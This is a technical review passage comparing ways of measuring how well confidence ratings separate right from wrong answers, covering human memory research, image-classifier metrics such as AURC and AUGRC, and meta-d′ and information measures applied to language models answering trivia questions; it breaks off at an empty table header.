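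The matched set shows that low accuracy alone doesn't cause this. Low accuracy does make the contrast look larger, though, because people can easily recognize a wild guess as a mistake when the question brings nothing to mind.

### Acting on confidence

A curve drawn from confidence ratings shows what would happen if someone withheld every answer rated below a threshold. People who decide which answers to give may not follow their own ratings. Control sensitivity is the extent to which they do.

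In the first experiment, volunteered answers had a mean confidence of 89%, and withheld ones 29%. The average gamma correlation between confidence and volunteering an answer was 0.97 in recall and 0.93 in recognition. These correlations were higher than those between confidence and being right, so the students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. On the deceptive questions, where confidence barely predicted whether an answer was right, the gamma between confidence and volunteering was still 0.88.

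Goldsmith reports in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?* that this correlation often averages 0.95 or higher among university students. Some studies have found lower control sensitivity in older people, people with mental illness and people on psychoactive drugs. They may have useful doubts about an answer but give it anyway. A curve based on their ratings would then overstate how well they screen their own answers, although someone else could still use the ratings to screen those answers.

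### Higham's alternative

Koriat and Goldsmith proposed a graph called the quantity–accuracy profile. It uses the first-pass answers to plot the quantity and accuracy scores at every possible threshold, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis. Unlike the risk–coverage curve, the profile therefore depends on the actual confidence values. If a person relabelled every 80% as 60% and every 60% as 40%, the profile would shift to the left.

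*No Special K!* (Higham, 2007) offered type-2 signal detection theory as an alternative. People answered questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and lost either a quarter of a point or four points per error. If a right answer earns one point, the ideal thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8. People also gave best guesses for the questions they skipped, which made it possible to calculate H and F. Penalties of this kind are based on the assumption that people either know an answer or guess blindly. The ROC curves did not fit that assumption, but they did fit a model with two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Higham and Higham later cautioned that it may not be valid to assume bell-shaped distributions for this kind of judgment.

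Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, use a simpler procedure. People answer every question once and mark each answer either "go for points" or "guess", and only answers marked "go for points" can gain or lose points. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of k for a wrong one, the average score per question is

pH − k(1 − p)F

A bias profile plots this score against the share of questions omitted, which is one minus coverage. In one of their examples, a person gets half the answers right and the penalty is one point. The person scores highest by omitting half the questions, where H is about 0.73 and F about 0.27. The score is then 0.5 × 0.73 − 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.23, compared with zero for answering everything.

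Earlier classroom research by Higham and Arnold found that psychology students omitted 25% of exam questions when omitting 10% would have been best. Those exams gave a small bonus for right answers marked as guesses, which may have encouraged caution. Arnold and colleagues told people their ideal omission rate after a test and had them choose again which answers to omit to match it, without changing the answers themselves. This improved their scores. In the last of the three experiments, people were also more likely to omit the ideal number on a later test without feedback. They had lost points at least partly because they chose a bad threshold for answering, which advice could correct.

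### Is overconfidence a misjudgment or a choice of threshold?

Higham (2011), in *Accuracy discrimination and type-2 signal detection theory*, and Goldsmith, in a reply in the same book, debated which method was better. They disagreed about what it means when someone who reports 80% confidence is right only 60% of the time. They agreed on how to measure knowledge, and Goldsmith considered the choice of statistic for ranking ability a minor issue.

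Koriat and Goldsmith treat overconfidence as a failure of self-monitoring, in which the person misjudges how likely the answers are to be right. In the signal detection account, each answer comes with some amount of inner evidence, and the person sets a cutoff on that evidence for each number on the scale. Saying "80%" means only that the evidence passed the cutoff for 80%. An overconfident person has set the cutoffs too low, which is a decision about how to use the scale, much like the decision about when to volunteer an answer. Goldsmith objected that this account leaves out how people turn cues, such as how quickly an answer came to mind, into a feeling of confidence. That process is much of what psychologists mean by self-monitoring.

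The two accounts can lead to opposite readings of the same experiment. Suppose a student volunteers every answer they rate 70% or higher. After a change in the test, they rate the same feeling of confidence as 60% (a scaling shift) but volunteer the same answers as before. Koriat and Goldsmith's threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.6, as if the student had become less cautious, but H and F stay the same.

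Now suppose that misleading information makes the student more confident in wrong answers, while the student keeps the same 70% threshold for volunteering an answer. This distribution shift lets more wrong answers clear the threshold, so F rises. Signal detection measures of bias would make the student look less cautious, even though the threshold hasn't moved.

Goldsmith suggests a partial test. A pure scaling shift moves all the numbers together, so the threshold and the average rating move in the same direction. If the threshold falls while average confidence, relative to actual performance, stays the same or rises, a scaling shift alone can't be the cause. If both fall, the person may have started using lower numbers, or may have become less confident and also relaxed the threshold.

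One of Higham's SAT results had this ambiguity. People who received feedback on their answers appeared to have a lower threshold than people who didn't. According to Goldsmith, Higham thought a scaling shift was the more plausible explanation. Goldsmith thought the feedback had made people less confident, and that they lowered their threshold so they could still answer a reasonable number of questions. The study lacked some of the data needed to decide between these explanations, including average confidence. Goldsmith also argued that distribution shifts should be the more common problem in memory research, because many experiments deliberately make people confident in false memories.

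Later experiments showed that scaling shifts do happen. In *Recalibration effects in judgments of learning* (Zawadzka and Higham, 2016), people studied word pairs and rated from 0 to 100% how likely they were to recall each one. Ratings of the original pairs rose when the researchers added harder pairs to the list and fell when they added easier ones. Using an ROC analysis, the researchers traced the change to the cutoffs.

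Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2013), in *Calibration of metacognitive judgments*, had people study and recall the same material repeatedly. From the second round on, people's percentage ratings were lower than their actual recall, but when they chose whether to bet on each item, the share they bet on matched the share they recalled. Apparently they gave low percentages to items they expected to remember. Both studies concern predictions of future recall, and ratings of answers already given may be more stable. Still, the studies are good evidence that a percentage from a person isn't always an estimate of a probability.

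### A person's 80% and a model's 80%

Suppose a fact-checker rates a claim true with 80% confidence and an AI model rates it false with 80% confidence. If a sample of scored items shows that, at 80% confidence, the fact-checker is right 65% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time, whoever combines the verdicts can adjust for that without knowing the cause.

The cause matters when the items change. If the fact-checker's ratings depend on the rest of the batch, as the word-pair ratings did, adding harder claims could raise the fact-checker's confidence in the original ones and make the adjustment wrong. A classifier that calculates its probabilities from one item at a time would give the original claims the same scores as before. Higham, Zawadzka and Hanczakowski (2016) argue in *Internal Mapping and Its Impact* that calibration research has neglected how people assign numbers to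 their inner evidence, and can reach misleading conclusions as a result.

If the cause is misplaced confidence in certain kinds of claims, a single adjustment won't work even within a batch. The fact-checker's 80% might be nearly accurate for ordinary claims and far too high for deceptive ones. The 65% would then be an average that fits neither kind.

The two curves avoid part of this problem because they use only the ranking of one evaluator's judgments. But if an analyst pools batches in which the fact-checker used the scale differently, a 70% from one batch may reflect stronger evidence than an 80% from another. The pooled ranking would then be worse than the ranking within each batch, and both curves would understate how well the fact-checker can recognize mistakes.

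## Image classifiers ranked differently by different summary scores

Koriat and Goldsmith could work out the best threshold for their students because they had set the payoffs. Researchers who compare methods for general use don't know what threshold a future user will need, so they often report performance averaged over all thresholds. The choice of average can change which method ranks first, as Traub and colleagues found in 2024 when they compared 13 confidence scores for image classifiers on six datasets.

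The datasets include photographs of house numbers (SVHN), small pictures of everyday things (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), images from wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and tissue slides (CAMELYON-17). The simplest of the 13 confidence scores is the largest probability the classifier gives to any class. Others average several runs of a network with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or use networks trained to learn when to abstain (DeepGamblers). Some of these methods change the classifier's predictions as well as its confidence, so they also differ in accuracy.

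### The area under the risk–coverage curve

The most common summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed it at a time when researchers had no agreed way to compare confidence scores. It is the average selective risk over all thresholds. If rₖ is the risk when the evaluator keeps its k most confident judgments out of n, then

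AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

For the ten verdicts with mistakes at ranks 4, 7 and 10, AURC is 0.167.

A low AURC can come from high accuracy, from good confidence or from both. Even a perfect ranking has to include mistakes once coverage exceeds accuracy, and its area is approximately

best AURC = (1 − p) + p ln p

In an example from Geifman and colleagues, a classifier gets about 29% of 10,000 CIFAR-100 images wrong, and its best possible AURC is about 0.048. They subtracted this minimum from the actual AURC to get the excess AURC (E-AURC), which is zero for a perfect ranking. The approximation of the minimum is poor with only ten verdicts, but adding up the risks exactly gives a minimum of 0.065 and an E-AURC of 0.103.

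Geifman and colleagues wanted E-AURC to allow comparisons across different problems, but it still depends on accuracy. If an evaluator with accuracy p has confidence unrelated to correctness, its AURC averages 1 − p, so its E-AURC averages −p ln p. This is 0.25 for an evaluator with an accuracy of 0.7 and 0.049 for one with an accuracy of 0.95. Lower scores are better, so the second evaluator scores about five times better, although neither can recognize its own mistakes. It even scores better than the checker in the example, which has informative confidence but an E-AURC of 0.103.

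*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* corrects this by dividing E-AURC by the value it would have if confidence were uninformative. The resulting normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for an uninformative one, whatever the accuracy. It is 0.44 for the ten verdicts.

### Generalized risk and the link to AUROC2

Traub and colleagues raise the more basic objection that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average, because it describes only judgments that have already cleared a threshold. Before anyone has chosen a threshold, they argue, the relevant quantity is generalized risk, the chance that an incoming item will be both kept and judged wrongly.

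Their alternative is the area under the generalized-risk curve (AUGRC), where the curve plots generalized risk against coverage. An AUGRC of 0.105 means that, averaged over all coverages, 10.5% of all items are undetected errors. The worst possible value is 0.5.

AUGRC has an exact relationship with AUROC2. To see it, draw a judgment at random and set the threshold at its confidence, which amounts to choosing a coverage at random. Then draw a second judgment. AUGRC is the chance that the second judgment is wrong and clears the threshold. That can happen in two ways:

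- The first judgment is right, the second is wrong, and the wrong one has higher confidence. The chance of drawing a right judgment and then a wrong one is p(1 − p), and the chance that the wrong one ranks higher is 1 − AUROC2.
- Both judgments are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − p)², and the second has higher confidence, which happens half the time.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC2) · p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)²

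For the ten verdicts, AUROC2 is 0.714 and p is 0.7, so AUGRC is 0.286 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.105. (Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the chance that two random judgments are either both wrong or include a wrong one that ranks above a right one. That chance is actually twice AUGRC, because it allows the two judgments to come in either order.)

The second term, ½(1 − p)², is the lowest AUGRC possible at a given accuracy p. Subtracting it from AUGRC and dividing the result by p(1 − p) gives 1 − AUROC2, so anyone who knows AUGRC and the accuracy can calculate AUROC2 exactly.

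If two evaluators are equally accurate, AUGRC and AUROC2 always rank them in the same order. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, compares two confidence scores taken from the same predictor. It confirms the identity linking AUGRC and AUROC2 to within 0.00001 on its data, and reports AUROC2 because AUGRC could not serve as an independent check. Traub and colleagues want a measure to reward accuracy, while Bernhardt and colleagues want to exclude it. For the same reason, their preferred measures can rank methods differently only when the methods differ in accuracy.

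### How much each mistake counts

A ranking with mistakes at ranks 2, 9 and 10 has the same accuracy and AUROC2 as the one with mistakes at ranks 4, 7 and 10, so its AUGRC is also the same. But its AURC is a third higher. The last row of the table shows a perfect ranking for comparison.

| Ranks of the mistakes | AUROC2 | AUGRC | AURC | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10 | 0.714 | 0.105 | 0.167 | 0.103 |
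| 2, 9, 10 | 0.714 | 0.105 | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0 |

Both areas are sums in which each mistake adds an amount that depends only on its rank. A mistake at rank k is among the kept judgments at every threshold that keeps k or more. When the evaluator keeps j judgments, the mistake adds 1/j to selective risk but only 1/n to generalized risk. Averaging over the thresholds gives the weight of a mistake at rank k:

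AURC weight = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)

AUGRC weight = (n − k + ½) / n²

With ten judgments, the weights are:

| Rank of the mistake | AURC weight | AUGRC weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.065 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Between the first ranking and the second, one mistake moves up from rank 4 to rank 2, and another moves down from rank 7 to rank 9. Each place changes AUGRC by 0.01, so these two-place moves cancel. In AURC, the upward move adds 0.083 and the downward move subtracts only 0.027.

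The ½ in the AUGRC weight comes from joining the points of the curve with straight lines and measuring the area under them as trapezoids. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, points out that using rectangles instead can change which of two classifiers scores better, because rectangles add a small amount for every mistake. For both rankings here, rectangles would give 0.12 instead of 0.105. The difference shrinks as the number of items grows.

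Traub and colleagues use an invented set of 20 predictions to show that AURC can improve even when accuracy and AUROC2 both get worse, but ten predictions are enough to show this. For example, one checker might make mistakes at ranks 1, 9 and 10, and another at ranks 4, 5, 7 and 8. The first has higher accuracy (0.7 against 0.6) and a higher AUROC2 (0.67 against 0.58), but a worse AURC (0.324 against 0.276). Its AUGRC is better (0.115 against 0.180).

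Traub and colleagues consider this a flaw in AURC. However, AURC's ranking is right for a user who needs only three verdicts, because the two risk–coverage curves cross at four and the second checker makes no mistakes below that.

### What changed in the benchmark

For each of the six datasets, Traub and colleagues drew 500 random resamples of the test images, ranked the 13 methods on each one and averaged the ranks. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six.

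That count may overstate the practical difference. On the original test sets of iWildCam, CAMELYON-17 and CIFAR-100, the same three methods lead under both measures. Part of the change came from tuning, because the researchers chose some methods' settings separately for each measure. On BREEDS, a dataset of broad object categories, one DeepGamblers variant came seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC. When the researchers chose the settings by AUGRC for both rankings, the variant was in the top two of each, and the same three methods led both. Some of the gaps between ranks are also tiny. On CAMELYON-17, the four best methods have AUGRC values from 0.00346 to 0.00347.

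The clearest reversal was on CIFAR-10, between the DeepGamblers method and a method based on Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and higher AUROC2, but the dropout method had the better AURC. On the original test set, DeepGamblers ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the dropout method ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

A few confident mistakes caused this. DeepGamblers got 446 images wrong, and four of those mistakes produced the first four peaks in its risk–coverage curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. The researchers found that many of the images behind both methods' most confident mistakes were ambiguous or had the wrong gold label.

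Wrong labels are a particular problem for AURC. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", a good classifier will confidently predict "cat", which will count as a confident mistake. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a classifier with 446 mistakes and a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.0010. Moving one of those mistakes to the top of the ranking would nearly double the AURC but raise AUGRC by only about a tenth. It is therefore worth checking the gold labels of the most confident mistakes before using AURC to choose between methods.

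### Reasons to give confident mistakes more weight

Some confident mistakes come from a poor confidence score rather than from labeling errors. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* examines an image classifier, EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose error rate never fell below 5% at any coverage and even rose when coverage became very low. Changing how the confidence score was calculated, without retraining the classifier, lowered the error rate to 2% at 55% coverage. The predictions and labels were unchanged, so the problem must have been in the original score. A user who needed an error rate of 2% would want a summary measure that is highly sensitive to this kind of failure.

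In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025), Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro study classifiers that label Android apps as malicious or harmless and refer uncertain cases to human analysts. Confident mistakes never reach an analyst, so the researchers chose E-AURC to give these mistakes the most weight. They rejected AUGRC because it gives less weight to risk at low coverage. They acknowledge that E-AURC still depends on the error rate, and report it alongside a measure of detection performance.

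Ranking 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score by E-AURC and by AUGRC gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the size of the gaps could differ a lot. The classifier DRMD was wrong on 13% of the 1% of apps it was most confident about, although the typical error rate across all apps was about 8%. With both measures multiplied by 100, DRMD was 0.87 points behind another classifier, DeepDrebin, on E-AURC but only 0.26 points behind on AUGRC.

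The smaller gap seems closer to what the analysts would experience. The study assumes that they can review about 400 apps a month, roughly 12% of the total, so coverage is about 88%. At that coverage, they would review neither a mistake in the top 1% of the ranking nor one in the middle. About 31% of DRMD's mistakes were among the 400 apps it was least certain about each month, compared with 30% of DeepDrebin's, so their confidence was about equally useful for choosing what to review. AURC gives extra weight to mistakes early in the ranking only because it includes coverages at which the user would keep very few judgments. This makes sense for a user who might work at such low coverage, but not for one who will always keep most of the judgments.

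If confident mistakes matter because their consequences are serious, AURC is also an indirect way to account for those consequences. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, while one of them makes its more serious mistakes with higher confidence. A measure that includes the seriousness of each mistake accounts for this directly.

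### AURC as a weighted error rate

The weights also have a simple form for large datasets. Zhou and colleagues proved that AURC is then an error rate in which each mistake has the weight

−ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of judgments with equal or lower confidence. A mistake in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3 and one at the 99th percentile 4.6. There is no upper limit, but the average weight over all ranks is 1, so AURC redistributes the ordinary error rate toward confident mistakes. The corresponding weight in AUGRC is G itself, which can't exceed 1.

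Because AURC is a weighted error rate, it can also serve as a training objective. Zhou and colleagues used it to fine-tune image classifiers and got a lower AURC than with the standard training loss. For one network on CIFAR-10, AURC fell from 0.050 to 0.045.

They also studied how well a small sample estimates the population AURC. The usual calculation is generally biased, but with n items its error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln n / n), so halving the error takes a little more than four times as many items. The weights are least certain for the most confident judgments, which affect the result most. With a few hundred items, one or two mistakes among those judgments can decide a comparison.

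In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) later moved closer to the position of Traub's group. They write that AURC gives extremely large weights to high-confidence examples even though the order among those examples usually means little. Their new training loss gives every example above a chosen confidence level the same weight.

AUGRC avoids the extreme weights, but comparing evaluators with it can still require many gold labels. When two evaluators give the same verdict on an item, its gold label can't affect which of them is more accurate, but it can affect which has the lower AUGRC, because a shared mistake counts more against the evaluator that was more confident of it. Kuboyama tested how many labels were needed to identify the best of several confidence scores for trained image classifiers. In ten such comparisons, finding the exact winner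 took 68–91% of the 10,000 available labels. Accepting any confidence score whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to 50–67%.

Papers published since 2024 have used different measures. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, reports AURC, AUROC2 and the selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports AURC and the coverage that a method can achieve at a given maximum risk. Figures for specific coverages or risks are more useful to someone who already knows roughly what threshold they need. When only some coverages are realistic, Traub and colleagues suggest calculating AUGRC over those alone.

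## Language models answering trivia questions

Unlike an image classifier, which picks from a fixed list of classes, a language model can answer a trivia question with any string of words. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) applied type-2 analysis to four models answering such questions and measured how much each model's accuracy rose when its least confident answers were withheld. Cacioli revised the paper twice in July 2026, first replacing the main measure of confidence quality and then correcting the scoring of the answers. Each revision changed the conclusions.

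### The questions and the confidence signal

The models were Meta's Llama-3-8B-Base and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. All are free to download and, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. Each answered 5,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 3,000 from the Natural Questions dataset at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. That makes 224,000 trials, but the main comparison uses only TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, or 5,000 answers per model. Cacioli registered the analysis in advance for three of the models and added Gemma-2 later under the same protocol.

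A model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability. Cacioli's confidence score is the average logarithm of these probabilities. It ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of the probabilities. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.71. The score partly measures fluency, because it depends on how predictable the wording is as well as whether the model knows the fact.

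Asking the model how sure it is, the obvious alternative, gives a coarse scale. Cacioli cites research by Dai in which more than 78% of models' ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

### Expressing confidence quality in units of d′

AUROC2 varies with task difficulty, so psychologists developed meta-d′ to correct for this. Meta-d′ is based on d′, the standard measure of type-1 ability in a two-option task.

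Suppose an evaluator marks claims true or false. Signal detection theory assumes that each claim produces some amount of inner evidence, and that the evidence from true claims and from false claims follows two bell-shaped distributions of equal width. The distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is d′. It can be calculated from two shares:

d′ = z(share of true claims marked true) − z(share of false claims marked true)

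Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. An evaluator who marks as true 84% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

In 2003 Galvin and colleagues worked out the type-2 ROC curve to expect from a given d′. Assume that the evaluator bases its confidence on the same evidence as its verdict, and is more confident the further that evidence lies from the cutoff between "true" and "false". If the cutoff is midway between the two distributions and the evaluator keeps only verdicts whose evidence is at least t standard deviations away from it, then

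H = Φ(d′/2 − t) / Φ(d′/2)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − t) / Φ(−d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The denominators are the shares of all verdicts that are right and wrong, and the numerators are the shares that are also confident enough to keep. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, give the general formulas for any cutoff. Two values of d′ show how much the expected curve depends on type-1 ability:

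| d′ | Accuracy | H at t = 1 | F at t = 1 | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Both of these imaginary evaluators use all their evidence when they rate their confidence. The second has a much higher AUROC2 only because it has better evidence.

Maniscalco and Lau reversed this calculation in 2012. They took an observer's actual confidence ratings and looked for the d′, called meta-d′, that would have produced them if the observer had used all the evidence. If an evaluator's real d′ is 2 but its ratings fit the curve for a d′ of 1, its meta-d′ is 1. Maniscalco explains in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* that researchers can then allow for type-1 performance by subtracting d′ from meta-d′ or by dividing meta-d′ by d′. The division gives the M-ratio, which is 0.5 in this example. A ratio of 1 means that the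 evaluator's confidence ratings drew on all the evidence available for its verdicts. The ratio can exceed 1 if more evidence arrives after the verdict.

Barrett and colleagues found that, in theory, meta-d′ is stable when an observer becomes more or less willing to say "true" or to report high confidence, except in relatively extreme cases.

### Language models on two-choice tasks

Meta-d′ can be used on language models if the task has two options. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three such tasks to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

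The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's ratings lost some of the information behind its verdicts. GPT-5's AUROC2 varied between tasks mostly because the tasks differed in difficulty, not because it knew its own mistakes much better in some than in others. Its AUROC2 was 0.87 for sentiment, 0.73 for speech or writing and 0.77 for the deleted word, but its M-ratio, which corrects for difficulty, was nearly the same in all three, at 0.86, 0.87 and 0.83.

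AUROC2 and M-ratio can rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC2 than Mistral-Medium on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

Coarse ratings also affect AUROC2. On the deleted-word task, Mistral-Medium used essentially two of the five confidence levels. Its AUROC2 was 0.55, while its meta-d′ was 0.86, which would give an AUROC2 of about 0.64 on a fine scale. Someone who wants to withhold doubtful verdicts has only the ratings the model gave, so 0.55 is the relevant figure for that purpose.

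Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-d′ wherever it applies, though they note recent evidence that the M-ratio depends partly on type-1 ability and on a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings.

### Why an open-ended answer has no d′

A model answering a trivia question always produces an answer instead of choosing between two options, so nothing corresponds to the share of false claims marked true. Without that share, there is no d′ to compare with meta-d′.

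The first version of Cacioli's paper used meta-d′ anyway. It treated correct and incorrect answers as the two kinds of item and confidence as the response, so both d′ and meta-d′ came from the same table of correctness by confidence. If the confidence scores for correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, the two values must be equal, so the M-ratio is 1 however well the model's confidence separates correct from incorrect answers. The four ratios were between 0.85 and 1.05, and their differences closely followed the relative widths of the two distributions, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

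That version reported that AUROC2 and the M-ratio ranked the models in opposite orders, and recommended choosing by the M-ratio. As evidence, it compared the models' accuracy on the half of the questions each was most confident about. Gemma-2, with a high M-ratio, got 77.4% of these right, against 70.7% for Mistral, which had the lowest M-ratio and the highest AUROC2. But on all the questions, Gemma-2 led by 17 points, with 60.0% against 42.7%. Withholding the less confident answers narrowed its lead to 7 points, as Mistral's higher AUROC2 would suggest.

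The results by subject changed even more. By M-ratio, geography was Gemma-2's best of the four subjects, and arts and literature was Mistral's worst. When Cacioli replaced the M-ratio in the second version, geography became Gemma-2's worst subject and arts and literature became Mistral's best, although the models' answers were the same.

Other researchers had already built on the first version. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) proposes finding a model's weakest subject and training its confidence there, using the first version's comparison of subjects as background. With the wrong measure, the training could target the model's strongest subject instead. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), repeats the finding of opposite rankings and the advice to prefer models with a high M-ratio.

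Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, restrict meta-d′ to two-choice tasks, as Cacioli now does. But Servajean and Servajean say that researchers can apply it to open-ended questions by relabelling answers as correct or incorrect, though some of its assumptions may then fail. The circularity in Cacioli's first version is a stronger reason not to do this, at least when both d′ and meta-d′ must be computed from the same confidence scores.

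For trivia questions, Park and colleagues instead use type-2 d′, which is z(H) − z(F), the shortcut that Galvin and colleagues had shown to be unsound and that Barrett and colleagues also criticized. Their objection assumes the standard model of a two-choice task, so it applies less strongly to open-ended questions, where the shape of the type-2 distributions has to be determined from data. Type-2 d′ still doesn't correct for question difficulty.

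### Confidence as information about correctness

Cacioli replaces the M-ratio with a measure from information theory, following a proposal by Dayan. The measure is the fraction by which knowing the confidence in an answer reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct.

The uncertainty before looking at confidence is the entropy of correctness:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

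The entropy is 1 bit when accuracy is 50% and zero when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Applying the same formula to the answers at one confidence level gives the uncertainty that remains at that level. The measure subtracts the average remaining uncertainty from the entropy, then divides the result by the entropy. It is zero when confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 when confidence fully determines whether an answer is correct.

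The person who checked 100 chatbot answers in the first example was right about 80 of them, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Of the 60 "sure" verdicts, 4 were wrong, leaving 0.35 bits of uncertainty. Of the 40 "unsure" verdicts, 16 were wrong, leaving 0.97 bits. The weighted average is 0.60 bits, so knowing the person's confidence removes 0.12 of the 0.72 bits, or about 17%.

Cacioli sorted the language models' confidence scores into eight bins. With limited data, even random scores appear to carry some information, so Cacioli shuffled the scores 2,000 times to estimate this bias and subtracted it.

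The measure doesn't assume bell curves or require a type-1 decision, so it works for any kind of question. But it does less than the M-ratio was meant to do, because it corrects for the number of mistakes but not for how hard they are to notice. A weak model gives many plainly wrong answers with low confidence, and these are easy to tell from its right ones. A stronger model gets those questions right, and its remaining mistakes are near misses that look much like correct answers. Its confidence could therefore be less informative even if its self-monitoring is equally good. Cacioli acknowledges this and doesn't attribute the differences between models purely to self-monitoring.

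In practice, the measure also adds little information beyond AUROC2 here. The models' accuracies are close enough to 50% that their entropies are nearly equal, and in the second version the models ranked in the same order on both measures.

### What withholding half the answers achieved

The third version reports each model's accuracy on the half of the questions it was most confident about. Llama-3-Base and Gemma-2 are useful to compare. The hit and false-alarm rates below were calculated with the conversion formulas.

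| | Llama-3-Base | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 47.8% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| Gain in percentage points | 26.2 | 17.4 |
| H at 50% coverage | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| F at 50% coverage | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| AUROC2 | 0.847 | 0.760 |

Llama-3-Base gained more from withholding answers, but Gemma-2 was still more accurate. It began 14.9 points ahead and finished 6.1 points ahead.

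Across all four models, the information measure put the gains in exactly the right order, but not the final accuracies. The first part is close to a matter of arithmetic. Combining the formulas for coverage and selective risk gives

gain = p(1 − p)(H − F) / c

At a fixed coverage, the gain depends on the difference between H and F and on p(1 − p), which is 0.250 for Llama-3-Base and 0.234 for Gemma-2. Because these two values are close, the model whose confidence better separates right from wrong answers should usually gain more. Final accuracy also depends on the model's starting accuracy.

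With only four models, there are also just 24 possible rankings, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the order of the gains. Thousands of answers per model make each model's figures more precise, but they don't make up for having so few models. With the second version's labels, the rank correlation between the measure and the gains was 0.80 instead of 1 because two neighboring models swapped places.

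Part of Llama-3-Base's larger gain also comes from having more room to improve. With a perfect ranking, it would have reached 95.6% at half coverage, a gain of 47.8 points, and it achieved 55% of that gain. Gemma-2 would have reached 100%, a gain of 37.3 points, and it achieved 47% of that gain. Llama-3-Base's confidence is still better by this measure, but the difference is smaller than in the raw gains.

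A less accurate model can sometimes overtake a more accurate one at lower coverage. With the earlier, faulty labels, Llama-3-Instruct was almost 6 points behind Gemma-2 on all questions but about 2 points ahead at half coverage. Whether this happens depends on the coverage a user needs, because the same separation between H and F raises accuracy more when fewer answers are kept.

### Better self-knowledge, more undetected errors

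The formula linking AUGRC to AUROC2 shows the same conflict averaged over all coverage levels. Its first term depends on how well confidence ranks the answers, and its second term is the lowest AUGRC possible for a model with a given accuracy.

| | Ranking term | Minimum | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 0.038 | 0.136 | 0.174 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.126 |

Llama-3-Base has a better AUROC2 and a smaller ranking term than Gemma-2, but a worse AUGRC. Its minimum possible AUGRC is higher than Gemma-2's actual AUGRC, so it would score worse even if its confidence ranked its answers perfectly.

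That doesn't make Gemma-2 the better choice for everyone. If Llama-3-Base's confidence scores ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, it would be 95.6% accurate at half coverage, compared with Gemma-2's 80.1%. AUGRC would still rank it below Gemma-2 because the average includes high coverages, where the accepted answers of a less accurate model must include many mistakes.

Newer models show a similar gap between self-knowledge and reliability. Park and colleagues asked models TriviaQA questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew each answer. Treating a "yes" as a judgment that clears the threshold gives each model a coverage and a selective risk.

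| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
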